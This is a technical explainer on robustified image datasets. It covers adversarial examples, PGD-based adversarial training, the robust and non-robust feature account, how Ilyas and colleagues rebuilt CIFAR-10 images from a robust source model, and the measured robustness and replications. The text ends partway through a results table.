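# Robustified datasets: training images that give standard training some adversarial robustness

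## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the two kinds of feature

A robustified dataset is a set of training images that researchers have altered so that an image classifier trained on them in the ordinary way becomes harder to attack. The attacks change an image so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the classifier gives a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built such a dataset from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They wanted to explain the classifier's weakness as much as to reduce it. If changing the images alone makes a classifier harder to attack, part of its weakness must have come from the images.

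Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers and returns one of the ten class names. A classifier's *clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test images that it names correctly.

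### Small changes and how to measure them

Neural networks can reach high clean accuracy and still be easy to fool. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that adding a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. An input altered in this way is called an *adversarial example*.

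"Slightly" needs a measure. Write $x$ for the original image and $\delta$ for the change, so that the attacked image is $x+\delta$. The *perturbation radius* $\varepsilon$ is the largest change an attacker may make, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of $\delta$. Two norms matter here:

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every one of the 3,072 values move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, all at once.
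- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The usual limit is 0.5. An attacker can spend that on a few pixels or spread it thinly; spread evenly, it comes to about 0.009 per value, a little over 2 steps on the 0–255 scale.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) takes both limits from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. Robust accuracies under the two limits are not directly comparable, because a change that uses the full 8/255 in every value has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times 0.5. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the customary 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors can spot images changed that much.

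*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after a specified attack is run on each one at a specified $\varepsilon$. The choice of attack matters because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the classifier's true robustness, and *RobustBench* (2020) warns that tests of this kind often overstate it.

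### Standard training, adversarial training and PGD

*Standard training* adjusts a network's weights, written $\theta$, to make its average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

Here $(x,y)$ is an image with its label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. In practice, training averages the loss over the training images. The formula doesn't include the loss at points near $x$, so a network can have a tiny loss at every training image and a huge loss at nearly identical images.

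*Adversarial training* puts the surroundings into the formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the allowed change to an image that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer minimum is training on the changed images. Each update changes the weights, so the attack has to be run again every time, and the method therefore takes a lot of computation.

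No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which works as follows.

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of it.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each of the 3,072 values, this gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
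3. Move the image a fixed distance $\alpha$ uphill. Under $\ell_\infty$, every value goes up or down by $\alpha$ according to the sign of its gradient; under $\ell_2$, the image as a whole travels a distance $\alpha$ along the gradient.
4. If the image is now further than $\varepsilon$ from the original, pull it back to the nearest point that is allowed. This is the projection. Under $\ell_\infty$ it means clipping each value, and under $\ell_2$ it means shrinking $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$.
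5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

For the $\ell_\infty$ case, one round reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

with $\Pi$ for the projection. PGD grew out of a simpler attack that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ and stops. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale. Seven steps could carry a value 14 away from where it began, so the projection does real work. Ilyas and colleagues used the $\ell_2$ version, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and seven steps of 0.1.

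To test how well PGD approximates the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though isolated worse points might exist. Measured robustness still depends on the strength of the attack. At the same $\varepsilon$, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 95.2% with standard training to 87.3%. A network with uninformative gradients can pass a PGD test even when there are adversarial examples close to the test images.

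### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The 2019 paper's explanation of all this rests on a definition of "feature" that is broader than the everyday word. For Ilyas and colleagues a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a single number. How furry an image looks would qualify, and so would some faint weighted sum of pixels that no person could describe. They treat the case of two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one. Their definitions are then:

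- A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label: $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$.
- A useful feature is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each image: $\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$. This is a *robust feature*.
- A *useful, non-robust feature* has a correlation clearly above zero on untouched images but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. An attacker can turn it against the label.

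The classifier in this framework adds up its features with weights, $\mathrm{sgn}\left(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\right)$, and answers with the sign of the total.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calculated the infimum for features that are weighted sums of the input. The correlation under attack equals the ordinary correlation minus $\varepsilon$ times the feature's sensitivity, which is the most the feature can change per unit of change in the input. A feature is non-robust when $\varepsilon$ times its sensitivity exceeds its ordinary correlation.

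*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy problem. Each input has one strong coordinate, $x_1$, which equals the label $y$ 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has $d$ weak coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. If $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 cancels most of the noise. The average has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1/30, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

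Now suppose an attacker can shift each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$ (an $\ell_\infty$ bound). For an input with label $+1$, the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each weak coordinate, which moves the means from $+0.1$ to $-0.1$ and makes these coordinates look just like those of an input from the opposite class. The strong coordinate goes from 1 to 0.8 and keeps its sign.

| Feature | Correlation with label | Correlation under attack | Accuracy alone | Accuracy under attack |
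|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate $x_1$ | 0.90 | 0.70 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak coordinate | 0.10 | −0.10 | 54% | 46% |
| Average of 900 weak coordinates | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Averaging removes the random noise but not the attack, because the attacker pushes all 900 coordinates the same way. The label "non-robust" also depends on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the average would keep about half its correlation and count as a robust feature.

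Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy in this problem applies to every classifier. With these settings, any classifier above 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Goh pointed out that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers a blend of a robust, useful feature and a fragile one that carries no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition has this flaw but hold that their experiments rule the case out in practice.

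### Why the data might matter

Standard training does not favour features for being robust. In the simplest version of the loss, which Ilyas and colleagues use for their argument, a feature matters only through its correlation with the label on untouched images. Standard training therefore favours the average in the table, at 0.95, over the strong coordinate, at 0.90. Adversarial training uses the correlations under attack, −0.95 and 0.70, and so favours the strong coordinate. For a linear classifier and a slightly larger $\eta$, Tsipras and colleagues proved that minimising the standard loss gives over 99% clean and under 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the adversarial loss gives 95% on both. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a similar effect in small trained networks. Adversarial training on synthetic data made a toy model drop exactly the features that the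 experimenters had built to be non-robust, including in settings where standard training kept every feature.

Standard training can also produce the same robust classifier without training on any adversarial examples. Deleting the 900 weak coordinates from the training data, or shuffling them so that they no longer correlate with the label, leaves only $x_1$ to learn from. Tsipras and colleagues tried something close to this with linear classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Standard training on only the features that correlate fairly well with the label produced a robust classifier. As they added weaker features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

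The robust and non-robust features of a photograph are not already separated, so removing the non-robust ones requires a stand-in for the list of features, which a trained network can supply. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes a deep network as a linear classifier on top of a learned *representation*, the activations of the layer just before the final one. This *representation layer* usually has far fewer activations than the image has pixel values. The activations serve as the features $f$ in the weighted sum above. If the network has been through adversarial training, they should be mostly robust.

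Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly what the representation layer of an adversarially trained network responds to. A new network given only standard training on these images resisted attacks far better than one trained on the originals. They concluded that non-robust features in the data account for part of the vulnerability, and in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) they said they were not claiming that the dataset alone is to blame. Work as recent as *Natural Jammers* (2026) still starts from the feature account, as is common, but both the result and its explanation are in dispute. Later tests with stronger attacks, including AutoAttack, found less robustness than the original evaluation had. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are useful in supervised learning but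 not under other ways of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data. The rebuilt images might also work because they carry information from the network used to make them. An appendix to the original paper by Ilyas and colleagues says that the procedure can be seen as a form of distillation, in which one model is trained to mimic another.

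## How a robustified image is made from a robust model

Distillation normally adds a term to the new model's training loss for imitating the old model. Ilyas and colleagues left the training procedure unchanged and instead built the imitation into the training images. To rebuild each image, they started from an unrelated one and modified it until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in an adversarially trained network, the *source model*. The rebuilt image keeps the original's label.

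### From a ship to a frog

The source model is a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, trained against PGD attacks of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5. Its weights stay fixed after training. For an input $x$, $g(x)$ is the list of activations in the model's representation layer, which has 2,048 entries in a standard ResNet-50.

Suppose the next training image shows a frog. This is the *target image* $x$, and the new image will inherit its label $y$. The task is to find an image $x_r$ whose activations match the frog's as closely as possible:

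$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Nobody can run a ResNet-50 backwards to read off such an image, so the team searched for one by gradient descent on the pixels. They picked another training image at random, say a ship, as the *starting image* $x_0$, and repeated the same step 1,000 times. Each step runs the current image through the source model and measures how far its activations are from the frog's. It then computes which change to the 3,072 pixel values would shorten that distance fastest, moves the image a fixed length of 0.1 in that direction, and clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 1. With $L(z)=\|g(z)-g(x)\|_2$ for the distance, one step is

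$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x^t-0.1\,\frac{\nabla L(x^t)}{\|\nabla L(x^t)\|_2}\right)$$

The last image in the sequence goes into the new dataset with the label "frog". The team did this for all 50,000 training images, drawing a starting image at random each time, and made the dataset public.

This is PGD with a different loss and without the limit $\varepsilon$. A step of 0.1, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by less than half a level on the 0–255 scale. A thousand steps can cover a distance of 100, and the two most distant images possible, all black and all white, are only about 55.4 apart ($\sqrt{3072}$), so the search can end up anywhere. The tutorial *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, from the team's robustness library, performs the same operation with $\varepsilon$ set to 1,000, which is no limit in practice. Because every step has the same length, the search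 ends up hovering around the closest match.

The frog appears because the source model is robust. Its activations respond little to small changes in the image, so the search has to alter the picture visibly to get from the ship's activations to the frog's. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting the search to a given $\ell_2$ distance from the starting image. They used Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs from ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes. With an adversarially trained network, they couldn't get close to the target's activations until they allowed a distance much larger than the $\varepsilon$ of 3 used in its training. Without the limit, the results resembled the target whichever image the search started from. With a source model given standard training, the search succeeds while barely changing the starting image, and the contrasting non-robust datasets depend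 on that.

Engstrom and colleagues also tried targets from classes the network had never trained on, as well as structured random patterns, and the results still resembled the targets. So a robust network's representation contains a lot of general information about how an image looks, and a robustified image of a frog probably inherits much more from its target than the features that identify it as a frog.

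The $\varepsilon$ used to train the source model determines how much of the target image carries over into the rebuilt image. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images with a series of source models, from one with standard training ($\varepsilon=0$) to one adversarially trained at $\varepsilon=1$. The less robust the source, the more the rebuilt image looked like its starting image. When the source was trained at $\varepsilon=1/32$, a ResNet-50 with standard training gave 83.7% of the rebuilt images the label of their target, while a network adversarially trained at $\varepsilon=1/2$ did so for 11.1%, about chance for ten classes. The barely robust source had passed on patterns that standard networks respond to and that a more robust network ignores. The standard network's figure fell to 69.2% with a source trained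 at $\varepsilon=1/2$ and to 56.3% at $\varepsilon=1$. A more robust source filters out more, including patterns useful to a standard classifier.

### Why the search starts from an unrelated image

If the search started from the target image, the activations would already match, so it would stop at once and return the original photograph with its non-robust features intact. Another frog photograph would be little better as a starting point, since its non-robust frog patterns would stay in an image labelled "frog".

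Ilyas and colleagues drew $x_0$ without regard to the target's label. A ship's fragile patterns are therefore equally likely to end up in images labelled "frog", "cat" or "truck", so they don't help a new model predict the label. The patterns are still in the images, but on average they are uncorrelated with the labels. In a finite dataset a little correlation remains by chance, typically about 0.004 for a feature with variance one and 50,000 images.

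The team also tried starting from random noise, which contains no fragile ship patterns. Noise is far from any photograph, and they used 10,000 steps per image instead of 1,000. The resulting images resembled the originals. The library's tutorial also starts from noise, a uniform grey picture with a slight random grain.

### Two conditions, of which the procedure enforces one

Ilyas and colleagues wrote down what the new data distribution should satisfy. Let $F_C$ be the features that the source model $C$ uses, which are its representation-layer activations. Write $\rho(f)$ for the correlation of a feature $f$ with the label in the original data, and $\hat\rho(f)$ for its correlation in the new data. The two conditions are:

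$$\hat\rho(f)=\begin{cases}\rho(f) & \text{for every } f \text{ in } F_C\\[2pt] 0 & \text{for every other } f\end{cases}$$

The first line requires the source model's features to be exactly as useful in the new data as in the original data, and the second requires every other feature to be useless in the new data.

The search enforces the first line, at least approximately. If $x_r$ has the same activations and label as $x$, then each activation has the same correlation with the label as before. The condition concerns only averages, but the search matches activations image by image. Results from Springer and colleagues suggest that the match is close. A network adversarially trained at $\varepsilon=0.5$ classified 86.5% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and also 86.5% of the versions rebuilt with an $\varepsilon=0.5$ source. Equal scores are expected if this network was itself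 the source, as it probably was. The same network scored only about 70% on versions rebuilt with sources trained at $\varepsilon=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=1$, so the match is specific to the source's weights and carries over only partly to other robust networks.

The search does not enforce the second line. The team had no list of the features outside $F_C$, so they could neither remove them nor check them. They relied on the random starting image, which makes those features useless at the start, and on an explicit assumption that the search does not affect features it isn't directly optimising. If that holds, the features outside $F_C$ stay as they were in the ship image, which is unrelated to the label.

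This is doubtful because every feature is a function of the same 3,072 pixel values. When the search changes pixels to move the source model's activations, it also moves every other function that responds to those pixels in the same direction. The second line is also impossible to satisfy literally. $F_C$ is a finite list of activations, so it doesn't include a half-and-half mixture of one activation and some outside feature. If the activation stays useful and the outside feature becomes useless, the mixture will still correlate with the label. The condition therefore has to be read more loosely, as meaning that any usefulness left in other features must come from the source model's activations.

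### The assumption in a linear case

A model small enough to solve by hand shows what the search does to other features. The example and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published paper.

Suppose an image has only two values, $x=(x_1,x_2)$, and belongs to one of two equally common classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$. The average image of class $y$ is $y\cdot(1,\,0.2)$, and independent random noise of variance 1 is added to each value. The first value therefore predicts the class well, and the second only weakly. The source model has a single activation, $g(x)=w\cdot x$, where $w=(0.8,\,0.6)$ is a vector of length 1.

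The distance to shorten is $|w\cdot z-w\cdot x|$, and its gradient always points along $w$ or directly against it. Gradient descent therefore slides the image along a straight line through $x_0$ in the direction of $w$, and stops where the activations agree:

$$x_r=x_0+w\,(w\cdot x-w\cdot x_0)$$

For example, if the target is $(1,\,0.2)$, with activation 0.92, and the starting image is $(-1,\,-0.2)$, with activation $-0.92$, the search moves 1.84 along $w$ and ends at $(0.472,\,0.904)$. This image has the same activation as the target, but its second value is more than four times the target's.

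Averaging over many targets and starting images shows the effect on the dataset as a whole. The starting images average to zero because their classes are random, so the average rebuilt image of class $y$ is $y\cdot0.92\,w=y\cdot(0.736,\,0.552)$. The table gives the correlation with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$, for four features before and after rebuilding.

| Feature | Original data | Robustified data |
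|---|---|---|
| Source activation, $0.8x_1+0.6x_2$ | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Perpendicular feature, $0.6x_1-0.8x_2$ | 0.44 | 0 |
| First value, $x_1$ | 1 | 0.736 |
| Second value, $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.552 |

The source activation keeps its correlation and the perpendicular feature, which the search never changes, loses all of its own, as the two conditions require. The second value does not meet them. It isn't a feature of the source model, but its correlation with the label nearly triples, from 0.2 to 0.552. (If each feature is rescaled to variance one, as in the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, the rise is from 0.20 to 0.46.) In general, a feature $v\cdot x$ ends up with correlation $(v\cdot w)(w\cdot\mu)$, where $\mu=(1,\,0.2)$. The correlation drops to zero only for features perpendicular to $w$, and for the others it is proportional to their overlap with $w$.

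If an attacker can make changes of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5, each feature in the table loses 0.5 from its correlation by Goh's formula, because its weights have length 1. In the original data, the perpendicular feature falls to $-0.06$ and the second value to $-0.3$, so both are non-robust. Rebuilding the images removes the perpendicular feature and raises the second value's correlation to 0.552, or 0.052 after the attack, so the second value barely counts as robust in the new data. The rebuilt data therefore overstate how reliable the second value is on real images.

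The next step is to fit a classifier to the robustified data. A linear discriminant is a standard method that takes the difference between the class averages and corrects it for the spread of the noise. It gives weights in the proportion $1:0.2$ on the original data and $0.8:0.6$ on the robustified data, which is exactly the source model's $w$. This happens because all the information about the class now lies along $w$, and the variation at right angles to it comes from unrelated starting images. The result holds whatever the shape of the noise, and would hold for any other $w$ that has some correlation with the label. This matters for the dispute over whether robustified images carry traces of their source model.

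The ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations, while the example has one. The pixel directions that alter the ResNet-50's activations change from image to image, so the search follows a curved path. The new network also learns its own features, whereas the discriminant only combined two given values. The example shows that the assumption can fail and in which direction, but not how badly it fails on CIFAR-10.

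### Signs of the same thing in photographs

Springer and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to measuring how useful non-robust features remain in robustified images, although they were asking a different question. They trained a classifier to use only non-robust features, by giving it images whose labels matched nothing but a small adversarial perturbation. It scored 46.8% on the original CIFAR-10 test images and 23.4% on the same images rebuilt with an $\varepsilon=0.5$ source. If the rebuilding had made every non-robust feature useless, the classifier should have scored 10%, the accuracy of blind guessing. Instead, it kept a little over a third of its margin above guessing.

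The classifier may have learned some robust features after all, since the perturbations might carry a small amount of robust signal. To control for that, Springer and colleagues trained a second classifier on data in which the robust features pointed to the wrong class. It still scored 14.3% on the same rebuilt images. That is only slightly better than guessing, but the margin is best read as a lower bound because the robust features were lowering the score. On a reduced-size version of Restricted ImageNet, where guessing gives 11.1%, the equivalent classifier scored 24.4%.

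Springer and colleagues assumed that the rebuilt images contain only robust features, and concluded that non-robust features are *entangled* with robust ones. On their account, a non-robust feature may respond to the texture of a dog's nose, while a robust feature responds to a larger pattern that includes the nose, so copying the larger pattern also copies the texture. The same figures are also evidence against the assumption that Ilyas and colleagues made, because the overlap with $w$ in the linear case represents entanglement. Robustification seems to remove much of the non-robust signal, but certainly not all of it.

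### Settings and cost

Teams that reuse the procedure keep its structure but change its parameters. For Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues trained the source model at $\varepsilon=3$ and took longer steps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* uses steps ten times as long on CIFAR-10, while Springer and colleagues used fewer, shorter steps. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) evaluates an $\ell_\infty$ version with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

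Each step on each image takes one gradient evaluation, which is a forward and backward pass through the source model. Rebuilding CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with 1,000 steps each therefore takes 50 million evaluations. Adversarial training with seven-step PGD takes eight evaluations per image in each epoch (one pass through the training set), seven for the attack and one to update the weights. That is 400,000 per epoch on CIFAR-10, so rebuilding the dataset takes as much computation as 125 epochs of adversarial training. The last column of the table gives the equivalent number of epochs for each setting, which is the number of steps divided by eight.

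| Source | Images | Start | Steps | Step length | Cost in epochs of 7-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | another image | 1,000 | 0.1 | 125 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | noise | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,250 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | another image | 2,000 | 1 | 250 |
| Springer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 test set | another image | 400 | 0.05 | 50 |
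| *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* | CIFAR-10 | another image | 1,000 | 1 | 125 |
| *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* | CIFAR-10 | noise | 10,000 | 1 | 1,250 |

For comparison, Engstrom and colleagues trained their robust Restricted ImageNet network for 110 epochs. Building the images with the default settings therefore takes about as much compute as training the source model, and starting from noise takes ten times more. The count assumes that a gradient with respect to the pixels takes about as long as one with respect to the weights, which is roughly true. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) reports that making a robustified dataset took about six hours with a smaller source network, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained at an $\ell_2$ $\varepsilon$ of 1.0. The method proposed in that paper skips the images and instead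 adds a term to the new model's loss that pulls its representation towards the robust model's, which is ordinary distillation.

The source model and the robustified images have to be made only once. Suppose every training run lasts 100 epochs. Adversarial training takes 800 gradient evaluations per image for each model. Robustification takes 800 to train the source model, 1,000 to make the images, and 100 for each new model trained on them. Robustification therefore takes less computation in total if three or more models are needed, which is useful provided that their weaker robustness is good enough.

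## What standard training on the robustified images achieves

Robustified images make a network harder to attack, though much less than adversarial training does. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues used standard training to train a new network on robustified CIFAR-10 images, and it kept about 48% accuracy against PGD attacks of $\ell_2$ length 0.25. A network trained the same way on the original images kept 4%, and an adversarially trained one kept 82%.

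### The 2019 experiment

The new network was a ResNet-50, like the source model, and trained only on the rebuilt images with their inherited labels. Training used stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, which updates the weights after each small batch of images.

The team chose the remaining settings by a grid search over 24 combinations. They tried three learning rates (0.1, 0.05 and 0.01) and two batch sizes (128 and 256), each with and without a tenfold cut in the learning rate, and with and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). For the robustified CIFAR-10 images they settled on a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128, the cut and augmentation. They do not say which score they used to choose. Using results on the test images would make the reported accuracy a little too high, but a search of this size could hardly raise robust accuracy from 4% to 48%.

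All the accuracies are for CIFAR-10's 10,000 original test images, which still contain all their non-robust features. An attacker could therefore exploit any of those features that the network had learned to use.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (ε = 0.5), original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
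| Standard, robustified images started from other images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robustified images started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |

When the procedure started from images, standard training on the robustified dataset reached 48.20% robust accuracy at ε = 0.25, about 58% of the 82.48% that adversarial training reached. At ε = 0.5, the radius used to train the source model, it reached about 31% of adversarial training's robust accuracy. As a control, the same procedure was run with a source model given standard training, and the resulting dataset gave almost no robustness.

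The gain in robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. The network trained on the image-started dataset scored 9.85 points below standard training on the originals, while adversarial training scored only 4.42 points below. Adversarial training was better on both robustness and clean accuracy, so robustified images can compete with it only on the amount of computation required.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers that survive the PGD attack. For the network trained on the image-started dataset, 56% survived at ε = 0.25 and 26% at ε = 0.5. For the adversarially trained network, 78% survived at ε = 0.5.

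The noise-started dataset did no better at the smaller radius but 7.55 points better at the larger one, far more than chance would explain with 10,000 test images. Ilyas and colleagues do not explain the difference. Starting from noise might help because noise contains no fragile patterns from another photograph. But the noise-started images also took ten times as many optimisation steps, which could be the reason.

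In their replies to critics, Engstrom and colleagues used the result as a counterexample to explanations that attribute adversarial vulnerability to a component of standard training, such as the optimiser, the ResNet architecture or batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations during training). If one of these made every network vulnerable whatever the dataset, a network with the same components could not become robust by training on different images. One dataset that works is enough for this argument, even if the resulting network is less robust than an adversarially trained one. The argument holds only if the robustness is real, and it provides little evidence about attack sizes at which the network still fails.

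### Where the missing robustness goes

To find out why the new network fell so far short of its source, Ilyas and colleagues attacked one network at ε = 0.25 on three sets of images: the robustified training set, the CIFAR-10 test set robustified by the same procedure, and the ordinary test set. The second set had the same kind of images as the first, but the network had not trained on them.

| Images under attack | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Drop from the row above |
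|---|---|---|
| Robustified training set | 77.33% | |
| Robustified test set | 62.49% | 14.84 points |
| Original test set | 48.27% | 14.22 points |

The first drop is a *generalisation gap*. Both sets are robustified, and the network does worse on the second because its images are new. The second drop comes from *distribution shift*, as the network trained on robustified images and is then tested on real photographs. The two drops are almost equal in size. More robustified images should narrow the generalisation gap but probably would not help much with the shift, since they would differ from real photographs in the same way.

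The two-value example from the linear case shows how such a shift can arise. Rebuilding made the second value look more reliable than it is on real images. If the ResNet-50 learned some features like this, it would lose robustness in the same way when tested on photographs.

The two drops explain only part of the shortfall. Even on its training images, the network failed on 23% under an attack of half the source model's radius. A ResNet-50 normally labels almost all of its unattacked training images correctly, so the attack probably caused most of these failures. One possible reason is that the images still contain non-robust features, as measurements by Springer and colleagues suggest. Another is that the standard loss doesn't account for the points around each training image. The breakdown can't distinguish between these explanations.

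### The attack checks of 2019

A weak attack would make all of these figures too high, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for that. They increased the number of PGD steps, up to 2,500, until the accuracy stopped falling. They also ran 1,000 steps with a different objective, the *Carlini–Wagner loss*, and searched over step sizes for each attack. No combination lowered the accuracy by more than 2%, and both attacks levelled off at 48.27%.

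The change of objective guards against a particular failure. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, gets very close to zero when a network is extremely confident in the right answer. Its gradient then also becomes tiny, and rounding can erase it. The Carlini–Wagner loss instead compares the network's raw scores for the classes. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class, the attacker tries to raise

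$$\max_{k\neq y} z_k(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)$$

and succeeds once this is above zero. The difference doesn't flatten out as the network becomes more confident, so it still gives the attack a direction to follow.

These checks could have exposed an attack that stopped too early, used the wrong step size or stalled on a flat loss. Even 2,500 steps made little difference, so the attack had not stopped too early.

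The checks were much less able to detect obfuscated gradients. Both attacks follow the gradients of the network under attack. If those gradients lead away from the adversarial examples, accuracy will still level off as steps are added, even though both attacks have missed those examples. Detecting this requires an attack that uses no gradients, or adversarial examples transferred from another network. The 2019 checks included neither, unlike the later tests with AutoAttack. Ilyas and colleagues also reported the long attacks only for the accuracy at ε = 0.25, so the 21.85% and 29.40% at ε = 0.5 have no comparable support.

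The team most likely ran both the attack checks and the breakdown on a network trained on the noise-started dataset. The plateau in the attack checks and the last row of the breakdown are both 48.27%, which matches the figure for that dataset. The figure for the image-started dataset, the team's default, is 48.20%. This hardly matters at ε = 0.25, since the two figures differ by seven test images, but it means the default dataset may not have had its own long-attack check.

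### Repeats from 2019 to 2026

In an early independent check, Preetum Nakkiran, a sceptic, trained models on the published robustified dataset and found that they "seemed non-trivially robust". His report appears in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which collects comments from outside researchers who had tested the original claims. Because he used the published images, his check covers the training and evaluation but not the making of the images.

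Later work used the method to evaluate other models. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes adversarial training on a main dataset and an auxiliary one together. To test whether this teaches a network better robust features, the researchers built one robustified dataset from a network trained this way and another from an ordinary adversarially trained network, then gave new networks standard training on each. The networks trained on the first dataset were more accurate and more robust, which suggests that some of the source model's quality carries over through the images.

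*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reported a full reproduction in January 2026. A ResNet-50 was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, the training images were rebuilt from it, and a new ResNet-50 was trained on them for 200 epochs. Clean accuracy was 84.5%, close to the 2019 figure, compared with 94.1% for standard training and 87.8% for adversarial training. The experiment was repeated with a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. The test attack was 100-step PGD.

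Their study also included *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. SAM is a useful comparison because it uses no adversarial images and no robust source model. A dash marks a combination without a published figure.

| Dataset | Training | ℓ∞ ε = 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
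| CIFAR-10 | SAM | 7.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard, robustified images | 42.2% | 9.3% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.2% | 78.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| SVHN | Standard | 47.7% | 17.5% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| SVHN | SAM | 64.0% | 29.4% | 8.3% | – |
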